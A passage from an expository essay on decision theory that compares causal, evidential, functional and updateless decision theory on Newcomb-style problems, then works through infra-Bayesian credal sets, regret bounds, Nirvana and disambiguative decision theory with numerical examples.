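| Smoking gene | smoke | abstain, unless the tickle defence works | smoke |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | refuse | refuse | pay |

The last two rows depend on how FDT uses observations. CDT and EDT agents use an observation to revise their credences. An FDT agent uses it to select which output to set, in this case the output for "the letter has come" or "the coin landed heads". It still counts the cases in which no letter comes or the coin lands tails. In XOR blackmail, its output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. Paying therefore loses $10,990 on average and refusing loses $10,000, so the agent refuses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the difference at $1,000 instead of $990, because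 its formula includes the payment even when no letter comes, but it also concludes that the agent refuses. After heads in counterfactual mugging, the FDT agent pays, because paying gains $4,950 on average and refusing gains nothing.

In a problem based on an example of Derek Parfit's, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert. She will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent that follows CDT or EDT would have no reason to pay once in the city. The driver can usually tell, so she usually leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she usually takes it to the city.

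FDT does not recommend resisting every threat. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will cost an agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts payment. A policy of paying costs the agent $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly predicts payment. Refusing is therefore better only if she makes that mistake with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agents who would refuse.

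The theory also gives stable advice about Death. An FDT agent expects Death to have predicted its choice of city, so it values both cities at zero and will pay a small sum for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Levinstein and Soares add the option of climbing Mount Olympus, where an agent who dies can talk with the gods. In either city, dying is worth $0 and surviving is worth $1,000. On Olympus, after the cost of the climb, dying is worth $500 and surviving is worth −$1. For any fixed location of Death, at least one city is worth more than Olympus, and CDT never recommends the climb. FDT and EDT both recommend it because Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the agent gets $500 on Olympus and $0 in either city.

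Newcomb-style problems do not require a supernatural or even an especially accurate predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. Each side receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other side receives nothing. Suppose the programmers cooperate when they predict cooperation and defect otherwise. The program's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defects. CDT recommends defecting, because defecting gives the program 1 more for any fixed move by the programmers.

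These examples favour FDT only if a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies this standard as the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. A critic can reply that some problems reward foolishness. A predictor might give money only to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make choosing this way rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. They call a problem fair if its outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, so nobody can yet prove that no such problem exists.

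### Choosing the whole policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose the complete policy with the highest expected value, using the credences it held before it observed anything. The agent then follows that policy whatever it observes. This leads it to pay in counterfactual mugging and refuse in XOR blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to formulate FDT in terms of policies, and think that choosing policies rather than individual actions matters only when several agents are involved. For example, two copies of an agent might see different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one turns left and the other turns right. The policy "left on 1, right on 2" wins every time, but a copy that considers only its response to its own number has to guess what the other will do.

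Choosing policies in advance can help even without an explicit predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice receives a high or low card, with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. She wants him to think the card is low, and she loses p² dollars if he assigns probability p to it being high. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing when the card is low, but Bob learns to treat a hidden card as high, so she loses $1 when it is high. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. If Alice decides only after seeing a low card, she will want to show it, whereas UDT recommends keeping it hidden. This game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, since Alice accepts a small loss with one card to avoid a larger loss with the other.

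UDT depends heavily on the agent's original credences. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, who pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse the first. If the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first is s, a policy of paying the first is worth $4,950 × (1 − s), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × s. Refusing is better if s is above about 0.33. A UDT agent has to use its original value of s, even when it knows that it is facing the first predictor. Another commenter asked why anyone should act on an outdated credence. The reason is that an agent that revised it would go back to refusing the first predictor, and so lose the $10,000 on tails. But the agent may never have formed a sensible credence about such strange encounters. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

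### Supposing a different output

An agent using FDT considers what would follow if its procedure gave an output other than its actual one. For a deterministic procedure with fixed inputs, a different output is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Statements about what would follow from a logical impossibility are called *logical counterfactuals*, or counterlogicals. In standard logic, a contradiction implies everything. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", then "if it had output 'both boxes', the second box would be empty" and "if it had output 'both boxes', the second box would be full" are both true. FDT needs a rule that makes the first statement true and the second false.

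Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory general account of what depends on a procedure's output FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula works only after someone has drawn the graph. Judea Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent method for these dependencies. Levinstein and Soares also acknowledged in 2020 that the theory needs a measure of similarity between procedures. Suppose a predictor runs last year's version of the agent's program, which made the same choice as the current version in 90% of tests. It is unclear whether an agent imagining a different output should imagine the old version's output changing too. The 90% figure doesn't show which is right, because a gene could match people's choices equally well without depending on them.

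Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which one is contradictory, whereas an FDT agent that has worked out its own choice has to suppose something it knows to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a deterministic CDT agent is in a similar position, because it can take only one action and must imagine taking others. This is a fair reply to a causal decision theorist who claims that only FDT relies on impossible suppositions. Still, CDT has Lewis's rule and Pearl's graphs for working out what would follow from a supposition, and FDT has no comparable method.

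A better reply is that the agent often does not need a general theory. It only needs to know how a particular predictor responds to each policy, and it can sometimes learn this without supposing anything impossible. In XOR blackmail, the rule for sending the letter specifies the predictor's response to each policy. If a predictor reads programs, an engineer can give it one program that takes one box and another that takes both, and observe how it fills the boxes. Both programs can exist, so neither test involves a contradiction. A policy-dependent environment records this information, and an agent can use it to find the best policy, although a causal decision theorist will object that the predictor has already read this particular agent.

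The engineer's test does not work when the agent faces a twin. Suppose the agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, made years ago on another continent. Replacing the agent with a program that cooperates would not alter the copy, so the test would show no dependence between them. Yet under FDT, the agent should reason as if its output also determined the copy's move. Justifying this requires a theory of logical counterfactuals. Without one, the agent has to rely on the correlation between the two moves, as in EDT.

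## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses as sets of environments

Functional decision theory requires a full account of what depends on the agent's procedure, whereas Kosoy and Appel start with an agent that knows only a few facts about its world. They published the proposal in 2020 as a series of online posts, in which Appel writes as Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes an agent that learns properties of its environment that are simple enough to compute and exploit, instead of learning the environment itself. Each hypothesis specifies one such property and leaves everything else open. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction because their own posts use outdated notation.

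### Knowing half of a sequence

For example, an agent might know that every bit in an even position of an infinite sequence is 0 and know nothing about the bits in odd positions. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences that give probability 1 to zeros in the even positions. The odd bits may all be 1, come from a fair coin, or follow an uncomputable rule, and the hypothesis is true in each case. The set is convex because any mixture of two distributions in it also gives probability 1 to zeros in the even positions.

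A Bayesian agent must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. In a later interview, AXRP episode 14 (2022), the host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. One of her answers was that the space of distributions over infinite sequences has infinitely many dimensions, and it is unclear what an average over such a space would be.

The worst-case rule and averaging also value bets differently. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the third bit is 1, and another pays $1 if it is 0. Under the worst-case rule, each ticket is worth nothing on its own, but the pair is worth $1. No single distribution gives these values, because if the first ticket is worth p dollars, the second must be worth 1 − p. An agent that averages therefore values at least one of the tickets at 50 cents or more, although it has no evidence about the third bit.

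An averaging agent can also stay wrong forever. Suppose someone who knows its averaged distribution sets each odd bit to the value the agent thinks less likely. The agent will never give the actual odd bit a probability above one half, however long it updates. The hypothesis about the even positions stays true, and an agent can keep using it.

A hypothesis can also include ordinary chance. If the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits may be anything, a ticket that pays $100 when the second bit is 1 is worth $50 to the agent, because that is its expected value under every distribution in the set. The agent evaluates a choice by its worst distribution rather than its worst outcome, so it doesn't assume that a fair coin will land badly.

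Other researchers had already developed much of this. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) credits Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built on such sets. It also notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to combine these ideas with reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and should improve as it learns.

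### From environments to laws

An agent that acts needs hypotheses about environments. Let E be a set of environments, and write μ^π for the probability distribution over outcomes that a policy π produces in an environment μ. A *crisp causal law* is the function Λ that maps each policy to a credal set:

Λ(π) = the smallest credal set containing μ^π for every μ in E.

The law is "causal" because it comes from ordinary environments, and "crisp" because its sets contain ordinary probability distributions, without the additional numbers that updating will require. Filling in the mixtures does not affect the worst case, since the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of its components. The guaranteed value of a policy under the law is

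V(π, Λ) = the lowest expected reward of any distribution in Λ(π),

and the worst-case rule selects the policy for which this is highest.

Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machines that each pay 1 or nothing. Before every pull, an unknown mechanism sets the first machine's chance of paying between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The first machine guarantees an expected payoff of 0.3 per pull and the second guarantees 0.4, so an infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the allowed values would do the same. But a Bayesian who is confident that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 would play the first, and the stated ranges allow that prior.

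Different sets of environments can produce the same law. Suppose the agent presses a left or right button and then sees a red or green light. One environment always shows red and another always shows green. A third environment shows red if the agent presses left and green if it presses right. Whichever button the agent presses, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two, so adding it to the set leaves the credal set for each policy unchanged. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the law as the hypothesis, rather than the set of environments that produces it.

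They also consider only policies that never randomize. An agent that wants to toss a coin has to treat the toss as an action and the result as an observation. The coin is then part of the environment, and a law can describe a coin that is biased or whose result somebody else can foresee. In Death in Damascus, the man's chance of survival depends on whether Death can foresee the result, so a theory that gave every agent a private source of randomness would settle the problem by assuming that Death cannot.

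### Regret against a law

Regret usually measures how much worse an agent does than the best policy for the true environment. An infra-Bayesian agent may have no hypothesis that matches the true environment, so Gelb's sequence defines regret relative to a law:

Reg(π, Λ) = the highest guaranteed value of any policy under Λ − V(π, Λ).

For the slot machines, always playing the first has a regret of 0.1 per pull, and always playing the second has a regret of zero. This standard is undemanding. If the chances happen to be 0.7 and 0.4 on every pull, an agent that always plays the second machine still has zero regret against the law, even though it earns 0.3 less per pull than it could have.

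*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies problems of this kind, in which each machine has a credal set of possible payoffs. It compares its standard with that of smoothed online learning, a neighbouring field where the learner competes with whichever hypothesis turns out best in hindsight. The robust bandit learner has an easier standard to meet, since it competes only with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. But it has to learn the credal set, which the learner in smoothed online learning knows from the start.

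An agent normally considers many laws. It gives each law Λᵢ a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the policy with the highest total

w₁ × V(π, Λ₁) + w₂ × V(π, Λ₂) + …

The agent therefore averages across laws but assumes the worst within each. The weights on laws determine how much regret under one law the agent will accept to reduce its regret under another. They need not be probabilities of competing descriptions of the world, because several laws can be true at once. Using them therefore doesn't commit the agent to assigning weights to environments too. It makes sense to give complicated laws less weight, since they generally take longer to learn. A law that allows anything to happen gives every policy the same guaranteed value, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

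In the slot machine example, the agent needs more than one law. Its single law lets the chances change before each pull, so a hundred wins in a row on the first machine would not persuade it to switch. Even if the chances never changed under this law, the agent would have no reason to experiment, because the true pair might be 0.3 and 0.4, in which case no amount of testing can guarantee more than 0.4. To benefit from a better first machine, the agent also has to consider narrower laws, such as one where the chances are always 0.7 and 0.4. Under that law, never trying the first machine has a regret of 0.3 per pull.

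### When an agent can learn a class of laws

Learning takes time, and how much early mistakes matter depends on the agent's patience. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1, and let a reward t steps in the future count γ^t times as much as one now. Rescale the rewards so that the largest possible total is 1. As γ approaches 1, any fixed number of early steps contributes an ever smaller share of the total. A class of laws is *learnable* if the agent can choose a policy for each γ, without knowing which of the laws are true, so that the regret against every law in the class approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

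Suppose the agent guesses each bit of a sequence before seeing it and earns a reward for each correct guess. It considers two laws. Under one, all the even bits are 0, and under the other, they are all 1. Both leave the odd bits open. An agent that knew which law held could guarantee just under half of the maximum reward by guessing every even bit correctly. An agent that doesn't know can guess 0 for the second bit, then guess that bit's actual value at every later even position. It gets at most one even bit wrong, which loses about 1% of the maximum total reward if γ is 0.99 and 0.1% if γ is 0.999. The class is therefore learnable, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits.

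Some classes of laws are not learnable. Suppose the agent must walk through one of two doors and can never come back. Under one law, the left door leads to full reward forever and the right door to none. Under the other law, the rewards are reversed. Whichever door the agent picks, its regret is 1 under one of the laws, however patient it is. Researchers call such irreversible mistakes traps. Bayesian agents face the same difficulty, and using sets of distributions does not remove it.

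If a countable class of laws is learnable at all, an agent that maximizes the weighted total above will learn it. The proof is short. For each law, the highest guaranteed value is a constant, so maximizing the weighted total is the same as minimizing the weighted regret

R = w₁ × Reg(π, Λ₁) + w₂ × Reg(π, Λ₂) + …

Since the class is learnable, some choice of policies makes the regret against every law approach zero. R also approaches zero for these policies, because the laws outside a large enough finite set have arbitrarily small total weight. The agent's own R is no larger, so it approaches zero too. No regret is negative, so Reg(π, Λᵢ) is at most R ÷ wᵢ, which also approaches zero. For example, if R is 0.00001, the regret against a law with weight 0.001 is at most 0.01.

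The main guarantee is that if the true environment is in the set from which a law was built, the agent's actual expected reward is at least the guaranteed value of its policy under that law. As γ approaches 1, this value approaches the best that the law allows. This holds for every law in the class that the environment satisfies, so the satisfied law with the highest guaranteed value sets the minimum expected reward. The environment can be far more complicated than anything the agent can represent, as long as it satisfies at least one law in the class.

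A Bayesian agent with a false model class has no comparable general guarantee. But the infra-Bayesian guarantee is only as useful as the laws in the class. If the only true law in the class is that anything may happen, the agent may be guaranteed nothing of value. The theorem also does not specify how patient the agent must be before its regret becomes small. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) addresses this for hypotheses that map each action to a credal set of observations. It uses a *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much the agent could be losing if the truth were a hypothesis that is hard to distinguish from its current estimate. One version discounts distant hypotheses gradually instead of excluding them at a sharp cutoff, so a hypothesis whose squared distance from the estimate is twice the permitted amount still counts for half of its regret.

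### Updating on an observation

A Bayesian agent that learns something new can condition its distribution on it and keep following its original plan. An agent that has a set of distributions and conditions each one separately may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

An agent is unsure whether it is in environment μ₁ or μ₂. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 in both. The agent chooses between acts a and b after heads and has no choice after tails. The rewards are as follows.

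| | Reward in μ₁ | Reward in μ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Heads, then b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |

Before the toss, the plan "a after heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in μ₁ and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in μ₂. The plan "b after heads" is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 in μ₁ and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 in μ₂. The guaranteed values are 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b, so the agent plans to choose a.

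If the coin lands heads and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each environment separately, a is now worth 1 in μ₁ and 0 in μ₂, while b is worth 0.4 in both. The guaranteed values are 0 for a and 0.4 for b, so the agent switches to b. It switches even though heads was equally likely in both environments and it knew before the toss what it would learn from heads. An agent that foresaw the switch would have given up to 0.3 to prevent it.

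The mistake is to forget the rewards after tails. Choosing a is risky in μ₂, but that is also the environment in which tails would have paid 1. Kosoy and Appel's rule therefore attaches two numbers to each distribution P, a scale s and an offset c, and values a plan at

s × (expected reward under P) + c.

At the beginning, s is 1 and c is 0. When the agent observes an event L, it makes three changes:

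- It conditions P on L, as Bayes' rule requires.
- It multiplies s by the probability that P gave to L.
- It adds to c the old s, times the probability of not-L, times the expected reward if L had not happened.

After heads, the scale is 0.5 for both environments. The offset is 0 for μ₁ and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for μ₂.

| | Scale | Offset | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.2 |
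| μ₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The guaranteed values are still 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b, so the agent keeps to its plan. They are the same as before the toss because, for each distribution, the scaled reward after heads plus the offset equals the plan's total expected reward at the start. The rule is therefore *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the act that looks better after an observation also looked better as part of the original plan.

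The scale matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose one gave it a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01. Conditioning each separately would discard this fifty-to-one difference. Scales of 0.5 and 0.01 preserve it, but with scales alone the second distribution would usually be the worst case, because its rewards are multiplied by 0.01. The offset corrects this by adding the reward expected under the second distribution in the other 99% of cases.

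The last step rescales the results so that a reward of 0 for certain has a guaranteed value of 0, and a reward of 1 for certain has a guaranteed value of 1. In the example, this means dividing everything by 0.5, which makes a worth 1 and b worth 0.4. The rescaled values are used to compare plans, not to predict the agent's reward. An agent that chooses a in μ₂ gets a reward of 0, although the rescaled value of a is 1.

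If the set contains only one distribution, every act has the same offset, so the offset cannot affect the choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this with a program that played four different pairs of slot machines. With identical hypotheses and random seeds, their infra-Bayesian agent had exactly the same regret as a Bayesian one at every step. Because the rule is linear, their program only has to update the corners of the set.

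One might object to keeping the original plan once the coin has landed, because the reward for tails is no longer available and b now guarantees 0.4 while a guarantees nothing. But before the toss, an agent that always reasons this way has an expected reward of 0.2 in μ₁ and 0.7 in μ₂, whereas an agent that keeps to its plan expects 0.5 in either. Keeping to the plan therefore loses 0.2 in μ₂ and gains 0.3 in μ₁. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the agent should judge its policy from the starting point, as updateless decision theory also assumes. The definition of regret uses that starting point, so an agent that drops its plan after an observation can no longer rely on the learning guarantee.

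Another drawback of consistency is that it makes updating depend on the agent's goals. A Bayesian can update beliefs without knowing what they will be used for, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to know its reward function to calculate the offset. If it would also have had a choice after tails, it has to know what it would have chosen. Two agents with the same laws and observations but different goals can therefore end up with different belief states.

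### Why the worst-case rule still takes both boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a set of environments can represent the agent's uncertainty about whether the second box is full. Suppose the agent's law comes from two environments, one in which the box holds $1,000,000 whatever the agent does and one in which it is always empty.

| Policy | Box full | Box empty | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
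| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows the worst-case rule takes both boxes, even if the set of distributions is narrower. If the agent knows that the chance of a full box is at least 0.98, the lowest expected value is $980,000 for taking one box and $981,000 for taking both. By the causal decision theorist's dominance argument, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under every distribution in the set, so its lowest expected value is also $1,000 higher.

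Experience does not change the choice either. In the repeated game against a perfect predictor, this agent does as badly as the Bayesian who considered only fixed chances of a full box. But its law is still true, because the law allows an empty box. The agent earns the $1,000 a round that the law guarantees, so its regret against the law is zero.

The law is true but leaves out the connection between the policy and the box. Its credal set for one-boxing includes an empty box, and its credal set for two-boxing includes a full one, although a perfect predictor makes both impossible. Without those two cases, the worst-case payoff would be $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take one box. Since a law can assign a different credal set to each policy, it could in principle exclude them. But if every environment in the set fixes the contents regardless of what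 the agent does, the impossible cases remain. Kosoy and Appel remove them by adding Nirvana, an imaginary best outcome that the agent receives whenever it acts against the prediction.

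## How an infra-Bayesian law represents a predictor

A law can represent a predictor if it excludes the cases where the agent contradicts the prediction. Kosoy and Appel build such a law from the problem's policy-dependent environment. They cannot put this environment into the law directly, because the environments in a law respond to the agent's actions and not to its policy. They first split the policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen.

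### One environment for each policy

Each of these environments is the policy-dependent rule with its policy input fixed at a particular policy, the *built-in policy*. The rule then gives probabilities for the next observation as if the agent followed the built-in policy, whatever the agent actually does. Newcomb's problem has two policies and therefore two environments. The second box is always full in the environment with one-boxing built in, and always empty in the one with two-boxing built in.

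On their own, these two environments lead a worst-case agent to take both boxes. Kosoy and Appel then add an observation called *Nirvana*. If the agent ever takes an action that the built-in policy would not take, the next observation is Nirvana, the history ends, and the agent receives the best possible reward.

| Policy | One-boxing built in (box full) | Two-boxing built in (box empty) | Guaranteed value |
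|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now takes one box. Every policy has an environment with that same policy built in, where the agent can never contradict it. The worst case is taken over a set that always includes this environment, so no policy can guarantee Nirvana, and the agent does not try to reach it.

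The built-in policy can differ from the predictor's forecast. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the environment with one-boxing built in fills the box with probability 0.99. A one-boxer who finds the box empty has still acted as the built-in policy would, so it gets $0 and not Nirvana. One-boxing then guarantees an expected $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values that evidential and functional decision theory give.

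Kosoy and Appel considered two ways to define the reward for Nirvana. The first makes it infinite. An environment with even a one-in-a-billion chance that the agent contradicts the built-in policy then has infinite expected reward, so it is never the worst case, but the mathematics becomes somewhat awkward. The second gives the highest ordinary reward at every later step. This is neater and fits learning theory better, but a finite reward may not outweigh the rest of the environment if the contradiction is very unlikely or far in the future.

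Infinite rewards are also why the agent's policies must not randomize. An agent that privately tossed a fair coin to choose between one box and two would contradict either built-in policy half the time. Both environments would then have infinite value, so the agent would prefer the coin to any definite choice.

The 2020 version also limits how far ahead a predictor can look. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it allows a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It doesn't allow a predictor that requires one-boxing in every future round, because a change of policy in the distant future could then empty the box today. Kosoy and Appel's proof that a best policy exists requires such distant changes to have little effect on the present.

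### Missing probability instead of Nirvana

Later versions of the theory use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and no longer need Nirvana. When the agent contradicts the built-in policy, that branch has no outcome and its probability disappears, so the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1.

A *contribution* on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome a number of at least zero, with a total of at most 1. For a coin, it might give heads 0.5 and tails 0.3. Gelb's 2025 exposition interprets the missing 0.2 as the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is calculated as usual:

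0.5 × (loss on heads) + 0.3 × (loss on tails).

The missing 0.2 adds nothing to this sum, just as a loss of zero would. A contradiction is therefore as good as the best ordinary outcome but no better, as in the finite version of Nirvana.

A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains every contribution smaller than any of its members. One contribution is smaller than another if it gives no event a higher probability. For example, 0.4 on heads and 0.3 on tails is smaller than 0.5 on heads and 0.3 on tails. Every supracontribution therefore contains the zero contribution, which gives every outcome probability 0. Since no loss is negative, including the smaller contributions never raises the highest expected loss. Adding them to any credal set makes it a supracontribution.

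The degree to which a distribution belongs to a supracontribution is the largest number p for which p times the distribution is in the set. Suppose the set contains a fair coin and everything smaller. A coin that always lands heads belongs to it to degree 0.5, because halving its probabilities gives 0.5 for heads and 0 for tails, which is smaller than the fair coin. Gelb calls such hypotheses *fuzzy* because a distribution can belong to them partially.

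The guarantee on a policy's expected loss gets weaker as the true distribution's degree of membership in the set falls. If the policy's highest expected loss over the set is 0.2 and the true distribution belongs to degree 0.5, then half of the policy's expected loss under the true distribution is at most 0.2, so the full expected loss is at most 0.4.

A *fuzzy law* assigns a supracontribution over outcomes to each policy. It comes from a set of *semi-environments*, which are like environments except that their probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1. To represent a predictor, the agent needs semi-environments that each have a policy built in and whose probability drops to 0 exactly when the agent contradicts that policy.

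### A supra-POMDP for a predictor

Gelb obtains these semi-environments from a generalized *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. In a POMDP, the agent may not see the world's full state. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities for the next state, and the state determines what the agent observes.

A fuzzy *supra-POMDP* has the same parts as a POMDP, but uses supracontributions instead of probability distributions. One supracontribution describes the starting state, and there is another for each state and action that describes the next state. The true probabilities may be any member of the relevant set, and they can change from one step to the next. A *copolicy* selects one member at each step, given the states and actions so far. Each copolicy produces one semi-environment, and these semi-environments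 together generate the law. The worst case for a policy is the copolicy that gives it the highest expected loss.

For a predictor problem, the state records the built-in policy and the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation. At the start of each round, any policy may be the built-in one, and the agent has no probabilities for them. The next state then depends on which of three cases applies:

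- **The action agrees with the built-in policy.** The built-in policy stays the same, and the policy-dependent environment gives the probabilities for the next observation.
- **The action contradicts the built-in policy.** The only possible contribution is zero, so all the probability on this branch disappears.
- **The round has ended.** A new round begins, and any policy may again be built in.

In Newcomb's problem, the starting state has either one-boxing or two-boxing built in. If one-boxing is built in, taking one box leads to a state where the agent sees $1,000,000, and taking both leads to no state. If two-boxing is built in, taking both leads to a state where the agent sees $1,000, and taking one leads to no state. No state contains an agent that has taken both boxes and received $1,001,000.

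### Disambiguative decision theory

Kosoy later stated the decision rule without states or transitions, and named it *disambiguative decision theory* (DDT). The agent has a belief Θ, which is a supracontribution over outcomes. Since an outcome includes everything the agent does, the belief also covers the agent's own behaviour. Let L(x) be the loss for an outcome x. Let C(π, x) be 1 if x is compatible with the policy π, and 0 if it is not. The value of the policy is

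D(π) is the highest value, over all contributions θ in Θ, of the sum of θ(x) × C(π, x) × L(x) over all outcomes x.

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest D(π). The name comes from the factor C. The belief leaves open which policy the agent follows, and multiplying by C removes every outcome the agent could not reach under π.

The belief for a predictor problem contains the distribution over outcomes that the policy-dependent environment gives each policy, all mixtures of these distributions, and every smaller contribution. The mixtures and smaller contributions do not affect the maximum, because the sum for a mixture lies between the sums for its components and the sum for a smaller contribution is no higher. With two policies, finding D(π) therefore takes only two sums, one for each built-in policy. These sums are also the values from one round of the supra-POMDP, because multiplying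 by 0 removes the same probability that a contradiction would remove.

### Newcomb's problem

Gelb gives $1,000,000 a loss of 0 and $1,000 a loss of 1. The belief comes from two distributions. In one, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 with probability 1, and in the other, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 with probability 1.

| Policy | One-boxing built in | Two-boxing built in | Highest expected loss |
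|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (all probability missing) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (all probability missing) | 1 | 1 |

The worst case for taking both boxes is the branch where two-boxing is built in. Taking one box has a loss of 0 in both branches, because the agent gets the million in the branch where one-boxing is built in, and no outcome remains to count in the other. DDT therefore recommends taking one box.

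### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the loss is 0 if the agent loses nothing, 0.001 if it pays $1,000, and 1 if the house has $1,000,000 of termite damage. The belief again comes from two distributions:

- With paying built in, the letter comes with probability 0.99 and the agent pays. With probability 0.01, no letter comes and the house has termites.
- With refusing built in, no letter comes with probability 0.99 and the house is sound. With probability 0.01, the letter comes, the agent refuses, and the house has termites.

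Here a contradiction removes only part of a branch, because the two policies act alike when no letter comes.

| Policy | Paying built in | Refusing built in | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 (0.01 missing) | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 (0.99 missing) | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst case for paying is the branch where paying is built in, which gives a loss of 0.01099. Refusing gives a loss of 0.01 in both branches, because the only remaining loss in each comes from a 1% chance of termites. DDT therefore recommends refusing. Multiplied by $1,000,000, these losses are $10,990 and $10,000, which are the average losses of agents that pay and agents that refuse.

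### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Gelb converts each amount into a loss of (10,000 − amount) ÷ 10,100. Receiving $10,000 has a loss of 0, losing $100 has a loss of 1, and receiving nothing has a loss of about 0.990.

| Policy | Paying built in | Refusing built in | Highest expected loss |
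|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 (0.5 missing) | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 (0.5 missing) | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The worst case for each policy is the branch where that same policy is built in, and DDT recommends paying. In dollars, a loss of 0.5 is an average gain of $4,950, and a loss of 0.990 is an average gain of $0.

For the policy of paying, the correct branch is the worst by only 0.005. Suppose the coin landed heads with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5. With paying built in, the expected loss from paying would be 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. With refusing built in, it would be 0.999 × 0.990, or about 0.989, and only 0.001 of the probability would be missing. The worst case would then be the branch with refusing built in, which misdescribes the agent. DDT would still recommend paying, because refusing has a loss of 0.990, but it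 would assign paying a loss of 0.989 when the agent's actual expected loss is 0.001.

An infinite reward for Nirvana would avoid this error, since even a 1-in-1,000 chance of it rules out the wrong branch. Missing probability rules out a branch only if enough of it is missing. The comparison also depends on which outcome has a loss of zero, so adding a constant to every loss can change the result.

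### Whether the theory assumes its answer

One reader objected that Nirvana is a manual intervention, because the theorist adds infinitely good cases to the table only so that the worst-case rule will ignore them, and might as well have crossed them out. On this view, infra-Bayesianism returns the answer the theorist put in.

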